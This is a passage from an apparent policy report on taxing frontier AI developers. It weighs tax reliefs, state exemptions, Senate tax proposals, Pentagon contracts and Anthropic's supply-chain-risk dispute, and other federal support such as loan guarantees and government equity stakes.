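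The rates depend heavily on how a company finances its investment. If it uses only shareholders' money, they are 9.3% for equipment and −30.3% for research. If it uses only borrowed money, they are −21.2% for equipment and −146.4% for research. The 9.3% rate is above zero because the Service also counts the tax that shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains.

Training a model requires both equipment and research, so companies have good reason to count as much of the spending as they can as research. Meta is claiming the research credit for equipment in its AI data centres, according to a September 2026 article by Wamhoff that ITEP lists. If the tax authorities accept the claim, the marginal tax rate on that equipment would fall from just above zero to well below zero.

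Buildings get less tax relief. The act extended expensing to structures used to make physical goods, but data centres don't make physical goods. If a data centre's building counts as ordinary commercial property, the marginal tax rate is 22.1%.

These reliefs are expensive but probably add little to investment. The Service expects the act to raise business investment across the whole economy by between 0.7% and 2%, though the effect on AI could be larger or smaller.

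### What the states add

State tax exemptions can help even a developer that has no profit. Many states charge no sales tax on data-centre equipment. Illinois exempts servers, software, cooling systems and building materials for up to 20 years if the owner invests at least $250 million, according to Fortune (2026). Local governments can also reduce property tax, which is due every year.

The official estimates of what this costs have grown quickly:

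- Georgia: $2.6 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026).
- Virginia: nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).
- Texas: more than $1 billion a year. ITEP notes that the estimate had been $130 million only 23 months earlier.

Such estimates usually assume that companies would have built the same data centres in the state without the exemption. If some would have gone to another state, the estimates overstate the lost tax revenue.

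Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how much a sales tax exemption can be worth. Fortune reports an estimate by Sherwood News, a financial news site, that Meta will spend about $35 billion on chips there. The combined state and local sales tax is 9.56%, so the exemption saves about $3.3 billion. Meta could have deducted the sales tax from its federal taxable profit, so the net benefit is about 7.6% of the cost of the chips. That is more than the subsidy of just under 5% that would cancel the effect of a 20% profit tax on new chips in the reference case.

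Meta already has this exemption, so it would not offset a new federal tax. But a state that wanted to keep attracting data centres could widen its exemptions after Congress passed the tax, and restore some of the return the tax had removed. Removing an exemption can be hard. When Virginia's legislature deadlocked over its budget in June 2026, the Senate's finance committee proposed a fee on data centres' diesel generators and left the sales-tax exemption in place.

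Korinek and Lockwood's argument for exempting business customers from token taxes also supports exempting business equipment from sales tax. But it would justify an exemption for every business, not just data centres.

### The chip-factory credit

The federal government subsidises chip factories far more heavily than the chips that AI companies buy. A 2022 law created a 25% tax credit for building and equipping semiconductor factories, and the 2025 act raised it to 35%. A company that spends $10 billion on an eligible factory gets $3.5 billion back, and can take it as cash if it owes no tax.

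In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to support extending this credit to AI data centres, AI server makers, and electrical equipment such as transformers. A credit paid in cash would help a loss-making developer immediately, unlike a deduction. If the credit covered the chips inside data centres, it would be worth about seven times the subsidy needed to cancel a 20% profit tax on them.

### Senator Wyden's proposal

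Senator Wyden wants to cut tax breaks for data centres and add a new tax on them. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by his Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, would end 100% bonus depreciation for new data centres and two smaller tax breaks for property investors. It would also tax operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate", with reductions for centres that contain equipment from before 2024.

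Receipts are hard to measure when a company such as Google runs its own models in its own data centres and does not bill itself. The staff would therefore calculate a minimum from the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any centre that does more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. Anthropic would probably count as such a customer, because it spends far more than that on computing. The operator would owe the tax but might pass some of it on in higher prices.

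The staff argue that companies are building so fast that they need no incentive. Economists at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes on investment, disagree. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) warn that a 4% tax on receipts takes 40% or more of a company's profit when that profit is 10% of receipts or less. At a profit margin of 25%, it would take 16%.

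They also analysed a narrower bill from Senator Mark Warner, which would only end bonus depreciation for AI data centres, with an exception for buildings that meet a high environmental standard. They expect it to raise $29.9 billion over ten years, starting with $6.9 billion in 2027 and turning into a loss of $1.1 billion by 2036. This pattern supports the argument that expensing mainly changes when companies pay tax. The size of the estimate is less certain, because they assume the bill would affect $65 billion of investment in 2027, while Wyden's staff put data-centre spending by the largest companies at roughly $700 billion in 2026. Some of that gap comes from exemptions and equipment that the bill would not cover.

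Wyden's two main changes would moderately reduce investment. If the tax on receipts were 3% and companies had to deduct the cost of chips in equal parts over five years, shareholders who need a 10% return would require new chips to bring in almost 10% more revenue than they require now. Investment would then be 3% to 9% lower in the long run, based on the Congressional Research Service's estimates of how companies respond. Lautz and colleagues fear that some investment would move abroad, because the tax would apply to data centres in the United States. Wyden's staff have left open how foreign data centres would be treated.

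### OpenAI and Anthropic

ITEP's figures come from the annual reports of publicly traded companies, so the 2025 totals do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The main question for both companies is how long their past losses will reduce their tax once they become profitable. Federal law lets a company carry losses forward indefinitely, but it can use them to offset no more than 80% of its taxable profit in any year and cannot use them to reclaim tax from earlier years.

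Anthropic's share-offering filing allows a rough estimate of how much tax its losses could save. Most of its loss for the first half of 2026 was a non-cash charge for convertible notes, which is probably not deductible. Its operating losses since the start of 2025 total about $8.8 billion and would save about $1.8 billion of tax at 21%.

If Anthropic carried forward $8.8 billion in losses and then had a taxable profit of $10 billion, it could deduct $8 billion of those losses. It would owe $420 million in tax, or 4.2% of its profit. It would have only $0.8 billion left to deduct the next year. Operating losses on this scale would protect a large, profitable developer from most tax for about a year.

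Share-based pay could extend this period considerably. Anthropic's valuation has risen sharply, and if its employees receive shares worth far more than when the company granted them, it can deduct the higher value.

Expensing for equipment helps Anthropic mainly indirectly. Anthropic buys much of its computing power from other companies, which own the chips and deduct their cost, so it benefits from those deductions only if the companies charge it less as a result. A developer that builds its own data centres can claim the deduction itself, but cannot use it until it has taxable profit.

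### An added tax on the same profits

An additional 20% tax on taxable profit, as the law now defines it, would raise about $22 billion from the four companies, or 7% of their US profit. The deductions in the first table reduced their $315 billion of US profit by about $207 billion, leaving $108 billion to tax. A developer like the one in the reference case, with the same mix of deductions, would owe about $1 billion a year instead of $3 billion.

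The tax would raise the least while the companies were building data centres fastest, because they would have faster deductions to subtract. Once the boom ended and they no longer had those deductions, it would bring in about $49 billion from the same profits. Gordon and Patel similarly warn that any real revenue from a windfall tax on AI may be years away, and would prefer to tax income from capital more effectively across the whole economy.

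With expensing, this kind of tax would barely discourage a profitable company from buying more chips, so the government would have little to offset. The tax would fall more heavily on chips bought just before it began, because the company would have deducted their cost at 21% but would pay 41% on the income from them.

Congress could instead tax the profit that companies report to shareholders, and a 20% rate would raise the full $63 billion from the four. But those accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years, so the tax would reduce the return on the next data centre, and keeping up the pace of construction would require a new subsidy. The companies would surely ask for an exception for equipment, like the one in the minimum tax. If Congress granted it, the tax would slow construction less but raise less money.

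## Can defence contracts replace taxed profits?

The defence contracts on public record are far too small to replace the profits a frontier developer would lose to a large tax. At a 10% fee, the reference developer would need about $30 billion of new government work a year to earn back its $3 billion tax bill. The Pentagon's best-known contracts with frontier developers can pay each company at most $200 million in total.

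### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the government can pay, and it may pay much less. OpenAI's award notice, reproduced by the contracts database HigherGov, shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the ceiling.

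The notice describes a fixed-amount agreement to build prototypes, not a cost-plus contract, so OpenAI keeps whatever it doesn't spend and pays for any overrun. Its profit could therefore be well above or below 10%.

Outsiders cannot easily find out how much more the Pentagon has paid since. It used an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from the standard contracting rules and, according to the journalist Jack Poulson, does not have to appear on USAspending, the government's public spending database. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

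More is public about the work itself, because a lawsuit produced over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also promised to brief officials on where AI is heading, forecast its risks and take part in simulated crises. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI places engineers with military commands. All this takes staff time that the companies would otherwise spend on other work, so only the profit from the contracts can offset a tax.

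Selling access to an existing model takes less extra work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work, including work with sensitive documents. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. To make a profit of $3 billion a year from that many users, a developer would need to make about $190 per user per month.

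Many defence staff probably don't use the government's AI tools heavily enough for defence contracts to replace taxed profits. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a subscription the official pays for, gets as much done as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox or build agents with it, although the Pentagon says staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there.

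In May 2026 the Pentagon also announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Reflection (a newer developer), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the chip maker Nvidia. The Pentagon did not say what it would pay, and an official told reporters that some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald.

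### How far the money goes

The table compares the published amounts with the reference developer's $3 billion tax bill, assuming that a tenth of every payment is profit.

| Public money | Amount | Profit at 10% | Share of the $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to OpenAI at signing, 2025 | $2 million | $0.2 million | less than 0.01% |
| One contract, paid up to its ceiling | $200 million | $20 million | 0.7% |
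| All four contracts, paid up to their ceilings | $800 million | $80 million | 2.7% |
| Defence work of nine AI companies in one year | $5.8 billion | $580 million | 19% |
| All the Pentagon's other transaction agreements, 2024 | $18 billion | $1.8 billion | 60% |

The last two amounts come from a July 2026 article in the Bulletin. The $5.8 billion was set aside for nine companies in the last fiscal year before the article and covers all their defence work, not only frontier models. The $18 billion paid for everything the Pentagon bought or developed under such agreements, in about 7,400 deals. Even if one developer had received the full $18 billion, its profit on that money would have been less than the tax.

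A higher profit margin would help, but not enough. Even if OpenAI had planned all the work anyway, making the full $200 million a gain, the money would cover only one-fifteenth of a $3 billion tax for a single year.

Pentagon spending on AI has grown from a low base. In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the Pentagon awarded about $670 million for AI projects to about 320 companies, according to Fortune (2024). That averages about $1 million per company per year.

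The Pentagon's largest budgets with "AI" or "autonomy" in their names mostly pay for other things. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. In late 2026, Congress was still arguing over total defence spending for fiscal 2027, according to news items published alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. A larger autonomy budget would mainly help drone makers unless the Pentagon also changed what it buys.

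Intelligence agencies might be spending more. The government publishes the total intelligence budget each year, but not what the agencies pay individual AI companies. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the company's prospectus. With about $35 billion of revenue in the year to September 2026, that would be less than $350 million from all government agencies, including intelligence agencies. The share might leave out sales through partners such as Palantir, a data-analysis company that built Claude into its military software. It also doesn't cover OpenAI or Google, which kept their Pentagon business when Anthropic lost its own.

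Washington might still be able to afford to offset a tax, since $30 billion is about 3% of the Pentagon's annual budget of nearly $1 trillion. But the Pentagon would have to buy AI on the scale at which it now buys ships and aircraft, and buy that much from each developer it wanted to compensate.

### Discounts for the government

Some sales to the government are closer to a gift from the developer than to a subsidy. Anthropic and OpenAI had both offered federal agencies their models for $1. Anthropic's offer was due to end on 31 October 2026, and on 27 October the company announced that it would be replaced by a 40% discount on the usual usage-based prices, according to Business Today. State and local governments can also get the discount.

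Anthropic estimates that the new discount could save the government $1 billion. If so, agencies would pay $1.5 billion for services with a list price of $2.5 billion, over an unstated period. But the deal has no minimum spend, so agencies may buy much less.

Whether the developer gains from such a deal depends on its costs. The reference developer spends $75 for every $100 of revenue. If government work cost as much as other work, a 40% discount would cut the price to $60 and turn a $25 profit into a $15 loss. But much of the $75 pays for training models, which costs the same no matter how many customers use them. If answering one more customer's requests costs only $40, the developer still makes $20 at the discounted price.

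A $1 price can't cover even those costs. Developers may accept the loss to make officials familiar with their models before charging more. Anthropic says weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February 2026, and about 500 government organisations now use its models. Nobody has independently checked either figure.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a developer loses most of its military business. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. According to Anthropic's petition to the appeals court, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later insisted on being free to use it for "all lawful uses".

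Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the military's use of Claude but kept two. It still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described the restrictions as much broader. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic also barred weapons development and battlefield management.

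Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to recount how the dispute escalated in early 2026. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. The next day Hegseth and President Trump announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

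Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. His department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred its contractors from using them in defence work.

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It says the signed terms rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, much the same limits Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that the surveillance limit covers personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Intercept's papers also included a request that OpenAI's models refuse the military less often, though both sides said this was a draft that never reached the final contract. According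 to The Commercial Dispatch, one of the May agreements calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously. The full texts are not public, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's rivals obtained weaker promises or the Pentagon found them easier to deal with.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and courts disagreed about them. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract did not fit that definition, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

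The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under that law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

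Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon could use the 2018 law against any AI supplier that trains its models to refuse military tasks. A developer that relied on defence contracts to offset a tax would then have good reason to stop training its models this way.

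Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government.

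The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. The Intercept cites reporting that American forces used it to help choose targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said it had been a mistake to rely on one company's model at all.

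### Anthropic's revenue after the ban

Anthropic grew very fast while losing the Pentagon's business. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives revenue for the first half and second quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz gives the third.

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | The dispute |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Pentagon moves most of its AI work elsewhere |
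| July to September | $16.8 billion | Appeals court upholds the ban |

The direct loss was small by comparison. In March Anthropic cut its forecast of annual public-sector revenue from more than $500 million to about $350 million, according to AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*. By the third quarter the company was taking in the $150 million difference in less than a day.

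Anthropic's executives were more worried about their other customers. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports. AllMind lists a $15 million deal that had already gone on hold and two financial companies that would not sign contracts worth $80 million unless they could cancel at will.

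Hegseth's first announcement threatened far more than Anthropic's military sales. Taken literally, it would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, because Nvidia also does business with the military (Axios, *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, 2026). The formal order only kept Claude out of defence work. If the government had enforced the broader version, Anthropic's revenue might have been very different.

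The growth has several likely causes unrelated to the Pentagon. LightSource points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which was bringing in billions of dollars a year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger OpenAI models and customers' dislike of some Anthropic models.

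The dispute may have won Anthropic some customers. Its app became the most popular free app on Apple's American store the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. But many businesses were already buying much more AI, so publicity probably explains only a small part of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic may also have lost billions of dollars of business, as it claims, and grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

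Investors accepted the risk. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is more than 400 times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract.

A developer that gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts can lose the Pentagon's business and still prosper. But contracts large enough to offset the reference developer's tax would bring in about 35% of its revenue. The developer would then depend on those contracts in a way that Anthropic never did, and refusing the Pentagon's terms would be much more dangerous.

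The government also has power over developers that do no business with the military. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the department relented.

### Does military research money lead to more private research?

Defence contracts could speed up AI by more than their fees alone would if they lead companies to do more research of their own, or by less if military work displaces companies' own projects.

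*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, studies this question by comparing industries across wealthy countries over time, and also individual companies in France. Governments may fund research in industries that are already about to expand, so a simple comparison could mislead. The paper therefore uses changes in national defence research budgets, which depend heavily on events such as the attacks of September 2001. It uses the way governments usually divided the money to predict how much of each change would reach each industry, then checks whether private research followed.

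One study found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' spending on their own research rose by about 5%. Employment of researchers rose too, so the money did not simply push up wages. One explanation is that laboratories and methods developed for the military also make commercial research cheaper.

The result suggests that defence contracts could help keep AI development going under a tax, but the size of the effect does not carry over to frontier AI. Suppose the government pays for $1 of research for every $100 that companies pay for. Applied literally, the estimate means that another 10 cents from the government would lead companies to spend $5 more, which is hard to believe. In the industries where defence research has mattered most, such as aerospace, the government's share of research spending was much larger. Frontier developers are also short of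 advanced chips, so a military project is more likely to displace their own work than in an industry that could easily expand.

### Gains beyond the fee

One reason a company might accept a small or unprofitable defence contract is the prospect of steady demand. A company that completes a prototype under an other transaction agreement can move to large-scale supply without competing again. The Pentagon's spending on such follow-on agreements rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Bulletin.

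Palantir has gone furthest in relying on defence contracts. The Pentagon has made its battlefield software a permanent budget item, and Palantir became profitable in 2022 after its military work surged. Even so, the Bulletin puts the Pentagon's payments to Palantir since 2008 at $1.4 billion or more, far less than the reference developer would need in a single year.

Steady demand can also make investors accept a lower return. If it lowered the return they required by one percentage point, the reference developer would save $600 million a year on its $60 billion of capital, as much as the fee on $6 billion of contract work. But neither a contract ceiling nor a discount deal with no minimum spend guarantees any demand.

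Companies need security approval to work on classified networks, which can keep competitors out. For a time Claude was the only frontier model on those networks, which gave Anthropic a near-monopoly. The 2025 contracts also let the companies receive military test data and briefings on the Pentagon's plans. Eight companies have now signed up, so none can expect to charge monopoly prices for long.

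Influence may be worth more than the contracts. The four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and OpenAI says it will join a working group of developers, cloud companies and officials. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the companies have a conflict of interest. She thinks they focus their risk forecasts on what suits them, including "a purported AI arms race".

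The nine AI companies also lobby about defence, and the Bulletin found that their spending on this rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in ten years. A tax concession could save much more than that. Cutting a 20% profit tax to 19% would save the reference developer $150 million a year, more than seven times the profit on a $200 million contract at a 10% margin.

A developer might also hope that the government would rescue it from bankruptcy if the armed forces relied on its models. Investors who expected a rescue would lend to it at lower interest rates, as they do to banks they think the state will save. But the Pentagon has deliberately spread its classified work across several suppliers since its quarrel with Anthropic, so it could more easily let any one of them fail.

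Working with the government can also make investors more cautious. Axios notes that venture capitalists used to avoid start-ups with deep government ties, except in biotechnology, because they found politics too unpredictable. If military work led the reference developer's investors to demand a return one percentage point higher, the developer would lose $600 million a year, or 30 times what it could expect to earn on a $200 million contract.

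## What else does Washington offer AI firms?

Apart from contracts and tax relief, Washington mostly helps AI companies without giving them cash. It shares computers, leases out land, speeds up permits and lends to power companies. All of this would probably be worth far less to the reference developer than its $3 billion tax bill. A federal guarantee on its debts could be worth that much, but the mention of one caused an uproar in November 2025. Washington has also begun taking shares in companies, which can work as a tax, support, or both.

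### Computers, land and power

The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, is a programme led by the Energy Department that aims to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. By July 2026 it had grown to 20 federal agencies with more than $5 billion between them, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon alone expected to contribute over $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year. Some of this may be money that the agencies would have spent on research anyway. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

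AI companies contribute to the Genesis Mission as well as earning from it. In October 2026, eleven companies promised it $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). By comparison, the mission's competition for research teams offered $293 million. Large teams had to include a private partner, and more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 winning teams.

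The companies hope to earn the money back later. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks as saying that after the investment "the revenue will flow". The gifts also cost less than they appear to. If OpenAI valued its $200 million gift at list prices, and it spends 40 cents answering requests for each dollar of list price, the gift costs it $80 million. But the revenue would have to be very large to offset much of the tax. If one developer received the agencies' whole $5 billion in a single year, a 10% profit would cover only a sixth of the reference tax bill.

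The Energy Department's laboratories also have some of the world's most powerful computers. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes two new systems at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Discovery and Lux. Under a deal from October 2025, the chip maker AMD and its partners supply machines and capital, the department hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing power. A developer that received $100 million of free computing time for work it had already planned would save that full amount. But it could rarely use the time to train a commercial model, because the laboratories give free time mainly to scientists who publish their results and normally charge the full cost to users who keep theirs secret.

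Federal land saves a developer even less. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres that private companies would pay for and own. Suppose a developer puts a $20 billion data centre on federal land worth $100 million and pays no rent. At a 10% return on the land's value, it saves $10 million a year. The sites appeal to developers mainly because some already have power lines and room for new power plants.

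Faster permits can be worth more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centres and the power projects that serve them. If a developer has spent $2 billion on a site that can't open without a permit, each year of delay costs its investors $200 million, assuming they could earn 10% elsewhere. Ending the delay costs the Treasury almost nothing, although neighbours may face more noise or pollution. Faster permitting also helps the next project directly, which a lump sum does not. But data centres on private land need many permits from state and local governments, which Trump's order does not bind.

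Loans for power plants help AI developers only indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart its reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the loan's interest rate is two percentage points below what a private lender would charge, Constellation saves $20 million a year, or about $3 for each megawatt-hour the reactor produces. Constellation probably keeps most of that saving, because Microsoft had already signed a 20-year contract for the reactor's power in 2024. A developer would gain more if the loan came before it agreed to buy the power, because it could then bargain for part of the benefit.

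Companies that receive any of these forms of support end up owning most of what they build. In the Second World War, by contrast, a federal agency called the Defense Plant Corporation owned many of the factories.

Stargate, the data-centre project most closely associated with the White House, did not use federal money. Trump announced it there in January 2025 alongside its backers, which Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* lists as OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. They planned to spend up to $500 billion by 2029. The money was to come from private investors and lenders, apart from MGX, which has ties to a foreign state. Trump offered to help with the power supply. Counting the $500 billion as American state support would therefore greatly overstate that support.

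### The argument over a backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could help pay for the company's chips and data centres. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to cover OpenAI's losses. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

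David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He made an exception for chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government. Altman also put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which helps explain why people took the remark seriously.

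A government loan guarantee lowers interest because lenders no longer risk losing their money. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a year and has a one-in-twenty chance of failing and repaying nothing. Lenders who want to earn 5% on average must charge about 10.5% to cover that risk. If the government promises to repay the loan, they can charge 5%, and the developer's interest falls from about $1.05 billion to $500 million.

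The guarantee costs the government nothing in most years, but one year in twenty it has to pay $10.5 billion. The average cost is $525 million a year, almost as much as the developer saves. American budget rules require agencies to record the expected cost of a loan guarantee at the start. The government could also charge the developer a fee equal to that cost, which would eliminate the subsidy.

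If the government charged no fee, guarantees on about $54 billion of such loans would save the developer $3 billion a year. If a 20% profit tax applied to the interest saved, the developer would need guarantees on about $68 billion to save the same amount after tax. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to spend several times these sums. A guarantee on new borrowing would also lower the cost of the next data centre. It might lead a developer to build data centres that are too risky, since the owners would keep the profits if the project succeeded and the government would repay the lenders if it failed.

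### Washington becomes a shareholder

By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for company shares or warrants, which can give the holder a right to shares later, according to Mint. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, puts the total at around $30 billion. At least 16 of the deals were in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 were in chips, and others were in quantum computing, including $1 billion for IBM. Mint's breakdown includes no frontier developer. Some of the deals may help frontier developers by making chips easier to get, but none gives them money to offset a tax.

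In the largest of the chip deals, the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion. Much of the $8.9 billion was grant money the government had already awarded Intel. It converted these grants into shares at $20.47 each when the market price was nearly $25, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive for nothing, though the money now came with fewer conditions.

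Canada's investment in a domestic AI developer is closer to ordinary finance. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake* describes a federal plan to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models, as part of a larger funding round. Cohere will receive the money in stages and must report on the jobs and investment it creates in Canada.

### OpenAI offers 5%

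Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. By June 2026 the talks centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not discussing this with the administration.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. No other developer had agreed, and the talks were at an early stage. The plan would probably also need legislation, since American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* points out that Congress would have to create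 the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to use the proceeds.

OpenAI may get something in return for such a gift of shares. Tom's Hardware notes that news of the talks came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of a new model at the government's request. A company has reason to want the goodwill of officials who can delay its products. Altman's proposal that everyone give the same amount is important because rivals would have good reason to fear that Washington would favour OpenAI if it alone gave shares.

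### Senator Sanders asks for half

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take ten times as much and make it compulsory. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Under "AI services", it counts only models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, but the other categories bring in many companies that train no such model. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business within 90 days, and the government would take half of only the AI part. After the split, Google could no longer deduct AI losses from its advertising profits.

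A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their voting rights. The president would choose its members from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place representatives on each company's board, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could do so even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

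The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That is about $350 billion a year. Under the bill, these payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come largely from dividends. The companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. That is more than twice the combined US profit that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported for 2025. Even with Nvidia and others contributing, dividends that large would leave much less money for new data centres.

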